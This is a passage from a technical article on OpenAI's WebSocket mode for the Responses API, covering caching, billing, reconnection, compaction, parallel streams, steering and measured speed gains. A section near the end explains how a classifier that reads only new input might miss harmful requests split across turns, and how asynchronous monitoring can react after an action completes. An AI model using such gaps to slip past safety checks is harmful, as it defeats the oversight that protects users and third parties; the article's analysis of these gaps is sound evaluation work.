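- "rendered tokens", meaning the conversation in the form of the integers that the model reads

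When the second response.create arrives, the server looks up the previous response in this cache and adds the test result to it. Without the rendered tokens, the server would have to convert the whole conversation from text into tokens again.

The cache reliably covers only the latest response in a conversation. A program that goes back three steps to try something else may have to rely on stored responses, if there are any.

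The program also has to resend some settings with each request. OpenAI's sample code repeats the tool definitions in the second message, even though the server has cached them. According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, general instructions to the model don't carry over if the program puts them in the request's separate instructions field, so a program that wants them to persist can put them in a message at the start of the conversation.

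A program can fill the cache before the developer has asked for anything. It sends a response.create message with the tools and instructions and sets the generate option to false. The server prepares them and returns a response identifier, but the model produces no output. The first real request then continues from that identifier and can start sooner. A code editor could do this when the developer opens a project, since the agent's tools are already set by then.

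### How much less data the client sends

Suppose the first request is 10,000 tokens long and each of 29 further turns adds 1,000. If the client sends the whole history every time, the 30 requests grow from 10,000 to 39,000 tokens and total 735,000. If it sends only what is new, they total 39,000. The difference grows with each turn.

| Number of requests | Tokens sent with the whole history each time | Tokens sent with only new items |
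|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 145,000 | 19,000 |
| 30 | 735,000 | 39,000 |
| 100 | 5,950,000 | 109,000 |

Real totals will differ from those in the last column. If tool definitions make up 3,000 of the first 10,000 tokens and the program repeats them in every request, the 30-request total rises from 39,000 to 126,000. But each turn's 1,000 tokens include the model's own output, which the server already has. If that output is 300 tokens per turn, the client sends 8,700 fewer tokens over the 30 requests.

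These are small amounts of data. English text averages about four characters per token, so 735,000 tokens come to roughly three megabytes, about the size of one phone photo. A decent internet connection can upload that in a few seconds total, during a run that may take many minutes. The larger saving is on OpenAI's servers. Yu and Nathan explain that the servers had treated each Codex request as independent and processed the full history again, even when almost none of it had changed.

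### Chaining responses over HTTP

Over HTTP, previous_response_id relies on stored responses, which OpenAI keeps for 30 days by default, according to OpenAI's guide to conversation state.

A program that already avoided resending the whole conversation sends about as much data in WebSocket mode as before. It benefits because the server can continue from memory instead of retrieving and preparing the conversation again. Codex had more to gain because it was still sending everything.

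### Prompt caching and the bill

The discount on cached input comes from prompt caching, a separate feature that also works over HTTP. As the model processes a prompt, it calculates intermediate results, known as key-value states, that let it refer back to earlier tokens. OpenAI saves these results, and the model can reuse them instead of recalculating them when a later request starts with exactly the same tokens.

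| | What it saves | Where OpenAI keeps the data | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| previous_response_id over HTTP | Sending the history again | Stored responses | 30 days by default |
| Connection-local cache | Sending the history and preparing it again | Memory, for one connection | Until the connection closes, at most 60 minutes |
| Prompt cache | The model's computation on a repeated beginning | The machines that run the model | 30 minutes or more on recent models, at most 24 hours |

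The two caches have warm-up options that are easy to confuse. The generate option prepares a conversation on a WebSocket, while the newer prewarm option fills the prompt cache for GPT-5.6 and later models.

Developers still pay for the earlier conversation in WebSocket mode. According to its guide to conversation state, OpenAI bills all previous input tokens in a chain of responses as input, even when the client uses previous_response_id. The guide makes no exception for WebSocket mode, which follows the same chaining rules. In the 30-request example, the client sends 39,000 tokens and the developer pays for 735,000.

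Prompt caching makes most of those tokens much cheaper. OpenAI's changelog lists GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026, at $2 per million tokens for input, $0.10 per million for tokens read from the prompt cache and $2.50 per million for tokens written to it. Without caching, the 735,000 tokens would cost $1.47. With perfect caching, each token is written to the cache once and read back in every later request, so the developer would pay about 17 cents for 39,000 tokens written and 696,000 read. The price would be the same over HTTP.

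Perfect caching is hard to achieve. Bolin describes a bug in Codex that caused cache misses by listing some tools in a different order from one request to the next. Cached tokens still count towards a customer's limit on tokens per minute.

### When the connection closes

A connection can last up to 60 minutes, after which the server sends an error and the program has to open a new one. The connection may also drop earlier, for instance when a laptop changes networks. The cache disappears in either case, so the program's next step depends on whether OpenAI has stored the responses.

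If OpenAI has stored the conversation, the program sends the new items and the latest response identifier over the new connection, and the server can load the conversation from storage, which is slower than continuing from memory. If the program set the store option to false, OpenAI has no copy to load and the server returns a `previous_response_not_found` error. The program then has to start a new chain by leaving out the identifier and sending the full conversation.

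An agent that runs with storage off should therefore keep its own complete record. OpenAI tells developers to save every item the model produces, including its reasoning, which the API returns in encrypted form. The program can't read the reasoning but can send it back after a reconnection so the model has access to it.

Recovery adds relatively few tokens if it happens only occasionally. If the connection drops after the first 20 of the 30 requests, the client has already sent 29,000 tokens. It then sends the whole conversation, which is 30,000 tokens, in the next request, followed by nine more turns of 1,000. The total is 68,000, less than a tenth of the 735,000 needed to send the whole history every time.

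A slow tool can run longer than the connection's time limit. If a test suite takes 70 minutes, the connection will close before the program has a result to send. The program will still get the result, and any files the agent edited will still be on the developer's computer, so the program should reconnect and continue rather than repeat the work.

If a request to continue a conversation fails, the server removes the previous response from its in-memory cache, even if the connection is still open. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's guide, this prevents the program from continuing with outdated state. A program that runs with storage off and sends a badly formed tool result must then resend the conversation, because it can't correct the result and retry with the same response identifier.

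### Compaction

Long runs also reach the limit of the model's context window, because the model reads the whole conversation even when the client sends only part of it. Compaction replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter version that preserves what the model needs to continue. The Responses API offers two main ways to do this, and they work differently over a WebSocket.

OpenAI launched server-side compaction on 10 February 2026. The developer sets a token threshold, which is 200,000 in the sample code in OpenAI's compaction guide. When the conversation passes the threshold, the server compacts the history as part of a normal response. The program continues as before, sending the latest identifier and only new items.

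The older method, from December 2025, uses a separate HTTP request. The program sends the full conversation, which must still fit in the context window, and receives a shorter set of items without a response identifier. It then starts a new chain on the WebSocket with those items as the input. OpenAI warns developers not to alter these items. After a disconnection, the program can also send them instead of the full history.

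With both methods, the compacted part is encrypted and not meant for people to read, so a developer can't easily check which details survived. For example, the record of a fix the agent had already tried might be lost. Like trimming a voice conversation, compaction can also reduce the cache discount, though the developer may still save money because later requests have fewer input tokens.

### Zero Data Retention

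Under Zero Data Retention, OpenAI promises eligible customers that it will not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request (OpenAI, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). According to OpenAI's page on data controls, the API treats storage as off for these customers, even if a request enables it.

WebSocket mode lets a client send only new items. The server keeps the previous response only in memory and discards it when the connection closes.

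The conversation stays in memory on OpenAI's server between requests, for example while a test suite runs, and can remain there for most of an hour. "Zero" retention here means that OpenAI keeps no lasting copy.

Turning storage off also does not give a customer Zero Data Retention. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may include prompts and responses. A customer needs OpenAI's approval to have its content left out of these logs.

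Some data may be kept even with approval. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. The prompt cache can hold encrypted key-value states, though not the original text, for up to 24 hours, which may be much longer than the connection-local cache lasts. If the agent uses an outside company's MCP server, that company's retention policy applies to the data it receives.

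### The overnight prototype

OpenAI's first prototype of WebSocket mode had a different design, which treated an agent's entire run as one long response. Yu and Nathan recount that an engineer on the Codex team produced the prototype by running a Codex agent overnight.

When the model produced a tool call, the server paused the model and sent the call to the client. The client ran the tool and returned the result in a message called response.append. The server added the result to the conversation, and the model continued within the same response.

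The Responses API already handled OpenAI's own tools in much this way. When a model uses web search, for example, it waits for the results and then continues the same response. The prototype extended this to tools on the developer's computer. In a run with 29 tool calls, the server prepared the request once at the start and did its final processing once at the end, whereas with separate requests it would have done both 30 times.

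Yu and Nathan call the design extremely effective, but it gave developers a less familiar and more complicated interface. Existing agent programs were written for responses that ended when the model called a tool, and they sent the tool's result in a new request. Developers would have had to rewrite that part of their programs to use the prototype.

The released version went back to response.create and previous_response_id, and used the cache to get as close as possible to the prototype's speed. Yu and Nathan don't give measurements for the prototype, so it is unclear how much speed OpenAI gave up.

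OpenAI also considered gRPC, a system for calls between programs that can stream in both directions. The company chose WebSockets because they simply carry messages, so developers could keep the same inputs and outputs, and because they fitted its existing systems.

Separate responses have another advantage, which Yu and Nathan don't discuss. Each has an identifier that marks a point from which a program can resume after a failure or try two different next steps. With one long response, OpenAI would have needed another way to mark those points. xAI documents a WebSocket mode for its own API that also combines previous_response_id with state held in memory.

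### Parallel streams and forks

At first a connection could handle only one response at a time. A program could send several response.create messages, but the server processed them in order. A developer had to open two connections to run two agents at once.

By November 2026, one connection could carry up to 16 responses at once. The program gives each request a stream name, such as "tests" for the agent fixing the failing test and "docs" for another agent updating the documentation. Events from both streams arrive mixed together, and each includes its stream's name so that the program can sort them. Requests on the same stream still run one after another. If 16 responses are already in progress, further requests wait.

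A connection accepts up to 32 different stream names, plus a default stream for requests without a name. Once it has used all 32 names, the program has to reuse one or open another connection. A name only determines the order of requests and where the events go, so the program still needs previous_response_id to continue a conversation, even if it reuses the same name.

Together, the two settings let a program fork a conversation. Suppose the agent has found the cause of the failing test and there are two plausible fixes. The program can tell the agent to try the first fix on the original stream, and send the same previous_response_id on a new stream with an instruction to try the second. Both branches start with everything the agent has found so far.

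Forking doesn't copy the developer's files. If both branches edit the same file, one may overwrite the other's work, so the program should give each branch its own copy of the code. Each branch also counts as a chain of responses, so OpenAI presumably bills for the shared history in both. Prompt caching should reduce the cost, since both prompts begin the same way.

If storage is off, a fork can fail when the original stream moves on before the fork has started. The cache keeps the latest response on each stream, so the original stream's new response can replace the one the fork needs. The fork then fails with previous_response_not_found. OpenAI advises waiting for the server to report that the fork is in progress before continuing the original stream. If a fork fails, the server leaves the shared response in the cache, so the original conversation can still continue.

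When several streams share a connection, an error in one request normally leaves the others running, but if the connection closes, every stream loses its cached state. To restore 16 unstored conversations of 30,000 tokens each, the program would have to send 480,000 tokens. A developer might reasonably prefer a few connections with several streams on each.

### Steering a response in progress

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI added a way to give the model new instructions while it is working. The feature requires a WebSocket and a model from the GPT-6 family, according to OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*.

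Suppose the model is writing a plan to fix the failing test when the developer adds, "Don't rename any public functions." The program sends a response.steer message with the instruction and the identifier of the response in progress. The server confirms that it has queued the instruction, but this doesn't mean the model has acted on it yet. The model first finishes its current item, as does any tool already running on OpenAI's servers. The API then ends the response, gives "steered" as the reason, and automatically starts a new response that includes the instruction. If the original response finishes normally first, the new one can still follow.

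This is a little like the prototype, since the client can add to work already under way, but the API still divides the work into separate responses, each with its own identifier.

If the model is waiting for the result of a tool that the program runs, the API holds the instruction until the program returns that result in an ordinary response.create message. The API then places the instruction ahead of the result. The program shouldn't send the instruction again.

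Steering can't undo earlier actions or stop a tool that has already started. If the agent has renamed a function, the file stays changed until the agent or the developer changes it back. If the agent has started a command that deletes files, the program has to stop the command on the developer's computer.

On the same day, OpenAI introduced asynchronous tool calls, which let GPT-6 Astra keep working while the program runs a tool. The agent could start a slow test suite and read the relevant code while it runs, whereas in the ordinary agent loop it would wait for the result.

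Queued instructions exist only on the current connection, and OpenAI doesn't store them with the original response. If the connection drops after the server has accepted an instruction such as "Don't rename any public functions", the new connection won't have it in its queue. The program needs its own record of the developer's instructions, and should check whether an instruction reached the model before sending it again.

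## How much time WebSocket mode saves

WebSocket mode shortens only part of an agent's run. Yu and Nathan divide the time that Codex spends on a task into three parts:

- API overhead, while OpenAI's servers check each request and prepare it for the model
- model inference, while the model reads the prompt and generates tokens
- client time, while the agent program runs tools and puts together the next prompt

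Time on the network belongs with the overhead, because every round trip adds some. If the mode changes only the overhead, the saving is:

share of running time saved = (old overhead − new overhead) ÷ (old overhead + inference time + tool time)

The saving can't exceed the overhead's original share of the run. If overhead takes up 15% of the time, removing all of it saves 15%.

### A worked example

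The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that at each step the model generates 200 tokens, the tool takes 0.5 seconds, and WebSocket mode cuts the overhead from 0.6 to 0.1 seconds.

| Seconds per step | Model at 65 tokens per second | Model at 1,000 tokens per second |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inference | 3.08 | 0.20 |
| Tool | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Overhead over HTTP | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Overhead in WebSocket mode | 0.10 | 0.10 |
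| Whole step over HTTP | 4.18 | 1.30 |
| Whole step in WebSocket mode | 3.68 | 0.80 |
| Share saved | 12% | 38% |

The mode saves half a second per step in both cases, but a step with the slow model takes four seconds without it. To save 40% at 65 tokens per second, the mode would have to remove about two and a half seconds of overhead from every step.

Longer outputs and slower tools reduce the share saved.

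| Change to the example | Saved at 65 tokens per second | Saved at 1,000 tokens per second |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 12% | 38% |
| The model generates 2,000 tokens per step | 1.6% | 16% |
| The tool takes 30 seconds | 1.5% | 1.6% |

A model that reasons at length before each action resembles the case in the second row, because hidden reasoning tokens also take time to generate. An agent that waits for a test suite resembles the case in the third row, and a faster model hardly speeds it up.

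If every step is the same, the formula gives the same percentage saving for any number of steps. In practice, longer runs should save a larger share of their time, for two reasons. The first request has no earlier conversation to reuse, so with a single tool call, only the second of two requests benefits, and the saving at 65 tokens per second is about 6%. Also, when Codex used HTTP, overhead grew during a run because OpenAI's servers processed a longer history with each request.

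WebSocket mode therefore helps most with an agent that makes dozens of quick tool calls with a fast model, such as one that searches code and makes small edits. It makes little difference for a chatbot, an agent with slow tools, or a model that spends a minute reasoning before each step.

Overhead also depends more on the number of round trips than on the number of tool calls. If the model makes three file-reading calls at once, the program can return all three results in one request. A developer whose agent reads files one at a time might save as much time by getting it to read several at once as by switching to WebSocket mode.

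### From 65 to 1,000 tokens per second

OpenAI built the mode because it was about to release a much faster model. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 generated roughly 65 tokens per second, according to Yu and Nathan, and the target for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark was over 1,000. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes Spark as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex that runs on chips from Cerebras, which builds hardware for fast inference. OpenAI released Spark as a research preview on 12 February 2026, eleven days before WebSocket mode became generally available.

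The smaller model and the new hardware account for the jump in token speed, and WebSocket mode let users notice it. Daniel Vaughan's *WebSocket Mode in Codex CLI* confuses the two effects by attributing the 65 tokens per second to overhead that hid a model already running at nearly 1,000. InfoQ's news report on the mode misreports tokens per second as "transactions per second".

In the effort that began around November 2025, OpenAI first made individual requests faster. Its engineers kept previously converted tokens and the model's configuration in memory, removed calls to intermediate services, and sped up some safety checks. Yu and Nathan report that these changes improved time to first token, the delay before output starts, by close to 45%.

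That wasn't enough for Spark, because the servers still reprocessed the history at every step. Users had to wait for the ordinary processors running the API before they could use the fast ones running the model. The team then turned to a persistent connection. After the launch, Spark reached its target of 1,000 tokens per second, with bursts of up to 4,000.

OpenAI's February announcement gives three more figures for the persistent connection and other changes to the Responses API together. Overhead per round trip fell by 80%, overhead per token by 30%, and time to first token by 50%. If the 50% has the same starting point as the earlier 45%, time to first token would have fallen to 55% of its original value and then to 50%, with most of the improvement coming before the persistent connection. OpenAI doesn't give the starting points, so this is only a possible reading.

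### What the servers skip or do in parallel

Because the server keeps the previous response in memory, it can avoid several jobs that it used to repeat. Yu and Nathan list four changes:

- Some safety classifiers and request validators, which check that a request is well formed, process only the new input.
- The server converts only the new text into tokens.
- It reuses its earlier decision about which model should handle the request and where to send it.
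- Billing and other work that follows a response can overlap with the next request.

The last change doesn't reduce the amount of work. The customer just no longer waits for it.

Opening a connection takes very little time by comparison, although descriptions of the mode often stress it. ComputeSDK's *OpenAI (Direct)* reports that for a new request to OpenAI, finding the server's address, connecting and setting up encryption took about 8 milliseconds, and the first byte of the response took another 485 milliseconds. Set-up would take longer for a user far from the server, but HTTP programs can also keep a connection open between requests. These measurements are somewhat uncertain because the page doesn't name the model and at one point describes the baseline as Anthropic's API.

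### Safety classifiers that read only new input

A safety classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as harmless or possibly dangerous, so that a company can block a request or look at it more closely. The classifier is faster when it processes only the new part of a conversation, but the meaning of a message can depend on what came before it.

If someone asks a coding agent for three programs in turn, one that lists every file on a network, one that encrypts files and one that deletes backups, each request has legitimate uses, but together they resemble ransomware. A classifier given only the third request may not flag it. Much of the new input in an agent's run is tool results, and whether an instruction on a web page is suspicious may depend on the user's original request.

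The change might not have made the classifiers less effective. A classifier can keep information from what it has already read, and one that judges each message separately doesn't use the history anyway. Yu and Nathan write that "some" classifiers changed, so others may still read the full history.

They don't name the classifiers that changed, say whether those classifiers retain anything from earlier turns, or give detection rates from before and after the change. They also don't say whether a later check covers the full conversation. There is no public evidence on whether detection got worse or stayed the same. A test that spread harmful requests over several turns and compared detection under the two connection methods could help settle this.

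According to OpenAI's changelog, misalignment monitoring arrived with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 for supported requests to the Responses API. It looks for potential problems while an agent works, and can raise a safety alert or stop the conversation for review. The monitoring is asynchronous, so the agent doesn't wait for it and could finish a harmful action before the monitor reacts.

The changelog doesn't specify how much of the conversation the monitor reads or whether "supported" includes requests in WebSocket mode. It also doesn't describe the monitor as a replacement for the classifiers. Misalignment usually refers to a model acting against the wishes of its users or developers, but in the ransomware example the model follows the instructions of a user with bad intentions.

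### The claim of up to 40%

OpenAI's guide to WebSocket mode states that runs with 20 or more tool calls finished up to roughly 40% faster. It attributes the gain to the open connection and the smaller inputs. Yu and Nathan also give 40%, but they credit caching, fewer network hops and faster safety checks as well as the persistent connection, which they call the most important factor.

How much a developer would gain by switching now depends on which explanation is right. Some of the earlier improvements applied to individual requests, so HTTP users presumably got them too. If the 40% compares the Responses API of late 2025 with WebSocket mode in 2026, a developer who switches now will gain less than 40%.

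Yu and Nathan also report improvements of up to 40% among the startups that tried the mode before its launch. That is better evidence for the mode itself if the startups ran HTTP and WebSocket versions side by side, but Yu and Nathan don't describe how the startups compared them. Neither they nor the guide gives the tasks, the number of runs, or the time that tools took. The 40% figure is the best result, or close to it, and OpenAI's launch range, as The Decoder reported it, started at 20%.

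The 80% cut in overhead per round trip is another check on the claim. It saves 40% of a run only if overhead took up half of the run, and 20% if overhead took up a quarter. Overhead could plausibly take up half of a run with Spark, but for a model generating 65 tokens per second, that would require very short outputs, quick tools and unusually high overhead.

"40% faster" can also mean either that the running time falls by 40% or that the speed rises by 40%. A 100-second run would take 60 seconds in the first case and about 71 seconds in the second, a reduction of 29%. OpenAI doesn't specify which it means.

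An unrelated speed-up could also have inflated customers' results. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex about 40% faster by improving its inference software. A company that compared HTTP runs from January with WebSocket runs from late February would have measured both improvements.

### What customers and outside testers measured

InfoQ reported early results from three companies. Cline, which makes a coding agent, saw a 39% improvement on work involving several files, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, saw gains of up to 30%. Vercel, whose AI SDK is a toolkit for building AI applications, saw latency fall by up to 40%.

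Vercel's figure covers only part of a run. In a launch-day post, AI SDK (2026) promised savings of up to 40% in "time to first byte", the wait before any part of a response arrives. If the first byte takes one second of a 4.5-second step, a 40% cut shortens the step by 9%. Vercel's figure therefore supports OpenAI's less strongly than the matching percentages suggest.

InfoQ's *Stateful Continuation for AI Agents* gives more detail on Cline's test and includes a separate benchmark of its own. Cline used GPT-5.2-Codex and compared WebSocket mode with its normal HTTP connection. Simple tasks ran about 15% faster, complex ones about 39%, and the best cases 50%. Complex tasks would be expected to gain more if the mode saves time on each round trip. But the article doesn't report how many tasks Cline ran or how long the tools took. It also doesn't report when Cline measured the HTTP version, so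 part of the gain could come from the February speed-up of GPT-5.2-Codex.

In its own benchmark, InfoQ gave the model three coding jobs: fixing a failing test, adding a search feature and reorganising the code that calls an API. InfoQ used a real model but simulated the tools, which returned prepared file contents and test results. Each job ran three times with each connection method, and the HTTP version sent the full conversation with every request.

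| Average per task, GPT-5.4 | HTTP | WebSocket mode | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total time | 40.8 s | 28.9 s | −29% |
| Time to first token, all turns | 1,253 ms | 1,111 ms | −11% |
| Time to first token, first turn | 1,255 ms | 1,075 ms | −14% |
| Data sent | 176 KB | 32 KB | −82% |
| Data received | 485 KB | 343 KB | −29% |

With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, total time fell by 15%. InfoQ concludes that its test supports WebSocket mode's advantage, but the WebSocket connection probably explains only a small part of the 11.9 seconds saved with GPT-5.4.

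Output started 142 milliseconds sooner per turn, and tasks averaged 8 to 11 turns, so this saved 1.1 to 1.6 seconds per task, or 3 to 4% of the original time. Sending less data can't account for the rest of the time saved, because uploading the extra 144 KB takes only about a tenth of a second at 10 megabits per second.

The data received fell by 29%, the same as the running time, so GPT-5.4 probably wrote less in the WebSocket runs, with shorter replies or fewer turns. It chose its own tool calls and when to stop, and the search-feature job took from about 5 to 15 turns. With so few runs, a couple of long ones over HTTP could produce most of the gap. Some of it may also come from savings that time to first token doesn't measure, such as lower overhead on each token or at the end of a response.

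Even the 142-millisecond difference may be due to chance. The biggest difference was on the first turn, when WebSocket mode had no earlier conversation to reuse, and InfoQ treats that difference as noise. The reduction in data sent is much more reliable, since it follows from how the mode works.

The amount of data uploaded matters more on a very bad connection. At 100 kilobits per second, uploading 144 KB takes over 11 seconds. InfoQ's writer became interested in the problem after a coding agent kept timing out on a plane's internet.

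Another small test comes from the developer of openai-oxide, a software library for OpenAI's API. The library's *Benchmarks* reports that five short calls to GPT-5.4 took 5,807 milliseconds over HTTP and 3,227 over a WebSocket, a drop of 44%. The HTTP connection was already open, so the gain didn't come from avoiding repeated handshakes. Each test ran five times in each of three sessions, and the reported figure is the median of the three session medians.

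The saving is about half a second per call, as in the worked example. The percentage is high because each HTTP call took little more than a second and the test had no slow tools or long outputs, which would lower it. A single call was also 30% faster, even though it had no conversation history to skip.

The time saved also depended on which library sent the HTTP requests. In a test with two requests, openai-oxide took 2,362 milliseconds over HTTP and 1,425 over a WebSocket, or 40% less. Another library, genai, took 1,641 milliseconds over HTTP, and openai-oxide's WebSocket time was only 13% less than that.

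xAI's figure for its own WebSocket mode is lower than OpenAI's but uses a stricter comparison. xAI measured up to about 20% lower latency on agent tasks with many tool calls. Its HTTP version already referred to the previous response by an identifier, so it didn't resend the conversation. xAI ran these benchmarks internally and doesn't describe the tasks, and its servers may gain more or less from the change than OpenAI's.

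| Measured by | What improved | Reported gain | HTTP version used for comparison |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Cline | Whole tasks | 15% to 39%, best 50% | Its usual HTTP connection |
| Cursor | Not specified | Up to 30% | Not specified |
| AI SDK | Time to first byte | Up to 40% | Not specified |
| InfoQ | Whole tasks | 15% and 29% | Resent the full conversation |
| openai-oxide | Five short calls | 44% | Connection already open |
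| xAI, own mode | Whole tasks | Up to about 20% | Already used response identifiers |

The results all show that the mode can save time, but none establishes 40% as a typical gain. A developer who already uses response identifiers over HTTP will probably see, at best, a gain closer to xAI's figure. Developers would get a better estimate than any of the published percentages by timing inference, tools and everything else separately in a few real runs, then putting the averages into the formula.

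### Codex, xAI and Vercel

Codex had moved most of its traffic to WebSocket mode by April 2026. According to Daniel Vaughan, its command-line version uses the mode by default when it connects directly to OpenAI, but developers who go through another provider have to turn it on. Some company networks block WebSockets, and Vaughan says a bug in some versions made the mode hard to turn off.

Cline was the first outside coding agent to add the mode, according to InfoQ's longer article. That article lists Cursor as still using HTTP, which seems to conflict with the 30% gain in InfoQ's news report. Cursor may have tried the mode without adopting it fully, or adopted it after the first article. An add-on for Vercel's toolkit also sends requests over a WebSocket. Socket, a company that tracks software packages, counted about 23,000 downloads of the add-on in a week, although automated systems account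 for many such downloads.

xAI's mode accepts the same basic messages as OpenAI's and also works without stored responses. It closes connections after 25 minutes, compared with OpenAI's 60, and handles one response at a time on each. The similarity makes it easier for a developer to support both companies. When InfoQ ran its tests, Anthropic and Google had no equivalent for text-based agents, and an agent that switched between providers needed HTTP anyway.

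On 27 July 2026, Vercel added WebSocket mode to its AI Gateway, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Dawkins and Zheng (2026), in *WebSocket support for OpenAI Responses API live on AI Gateway*, repeat OpenAI's 40% figure but give no measurement of their own. Vercel's *OpenAI Responses API WebSocket Mode with AI Gateway* also lists tighter limits, with a maximum connection time of about 13 minutes and only one model per connection. An agent that works for an hour would have to reconnect at least four times, and resend its conversation each time if it runs without storage.

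HTTP remains simpler for some systems, even when they make many tool calls. Serverless functions, which start up to handle one request and then shut down, can't hold a connection open. HTTP requests are also easier to record and replay when debugging.

### Ultrafast models

Overhead became a larger part of the wait again in the second half of 2026, when OpenAI began to run its most capable models at speeds close to Spark's. On 13 August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) introduced a service tier for GPT-5.6 Sol for selected customers. In this tier, the model runs on Cerebras hardware and generates up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed.

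OpenAI introduced an Ultrafast tier for GPT-6 Astra on 29 September and for GPT-6.1 Sol on 8 October. Astra's version runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and generates tokens up to eight times as fast as the standard tier, according to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026). Developers can combine the tier with WebSocket mode, at least through Vercel's gateway, whose documentation includes an example with GPT-6 Astra.

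The published figures imply a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the other numbers from the worked example, WebSocket mode would save about 10% of the time each step takes at that speed, and 37% at 750 tokens per second.

Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) gives some idea of how much of the wait remains when only the model gets faster. It compared the standard and Ultrafast versions in Codex on GDPval, a set of professional work tasks. Ultrafast finished whole tasks 5.6 times as fast, well short of 14 times.

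If token generation was 14 times as fast throughout, about 12% of the original running time must have gone to other work. That work would take up nearly two-thirds of the faster runs, or about half if generation was only ten times as fast. It includes running tools and reading prompts as well as API overhead, so WebSocket mode can remove only some of it. Cerebras doesn't report the time for each part separately.
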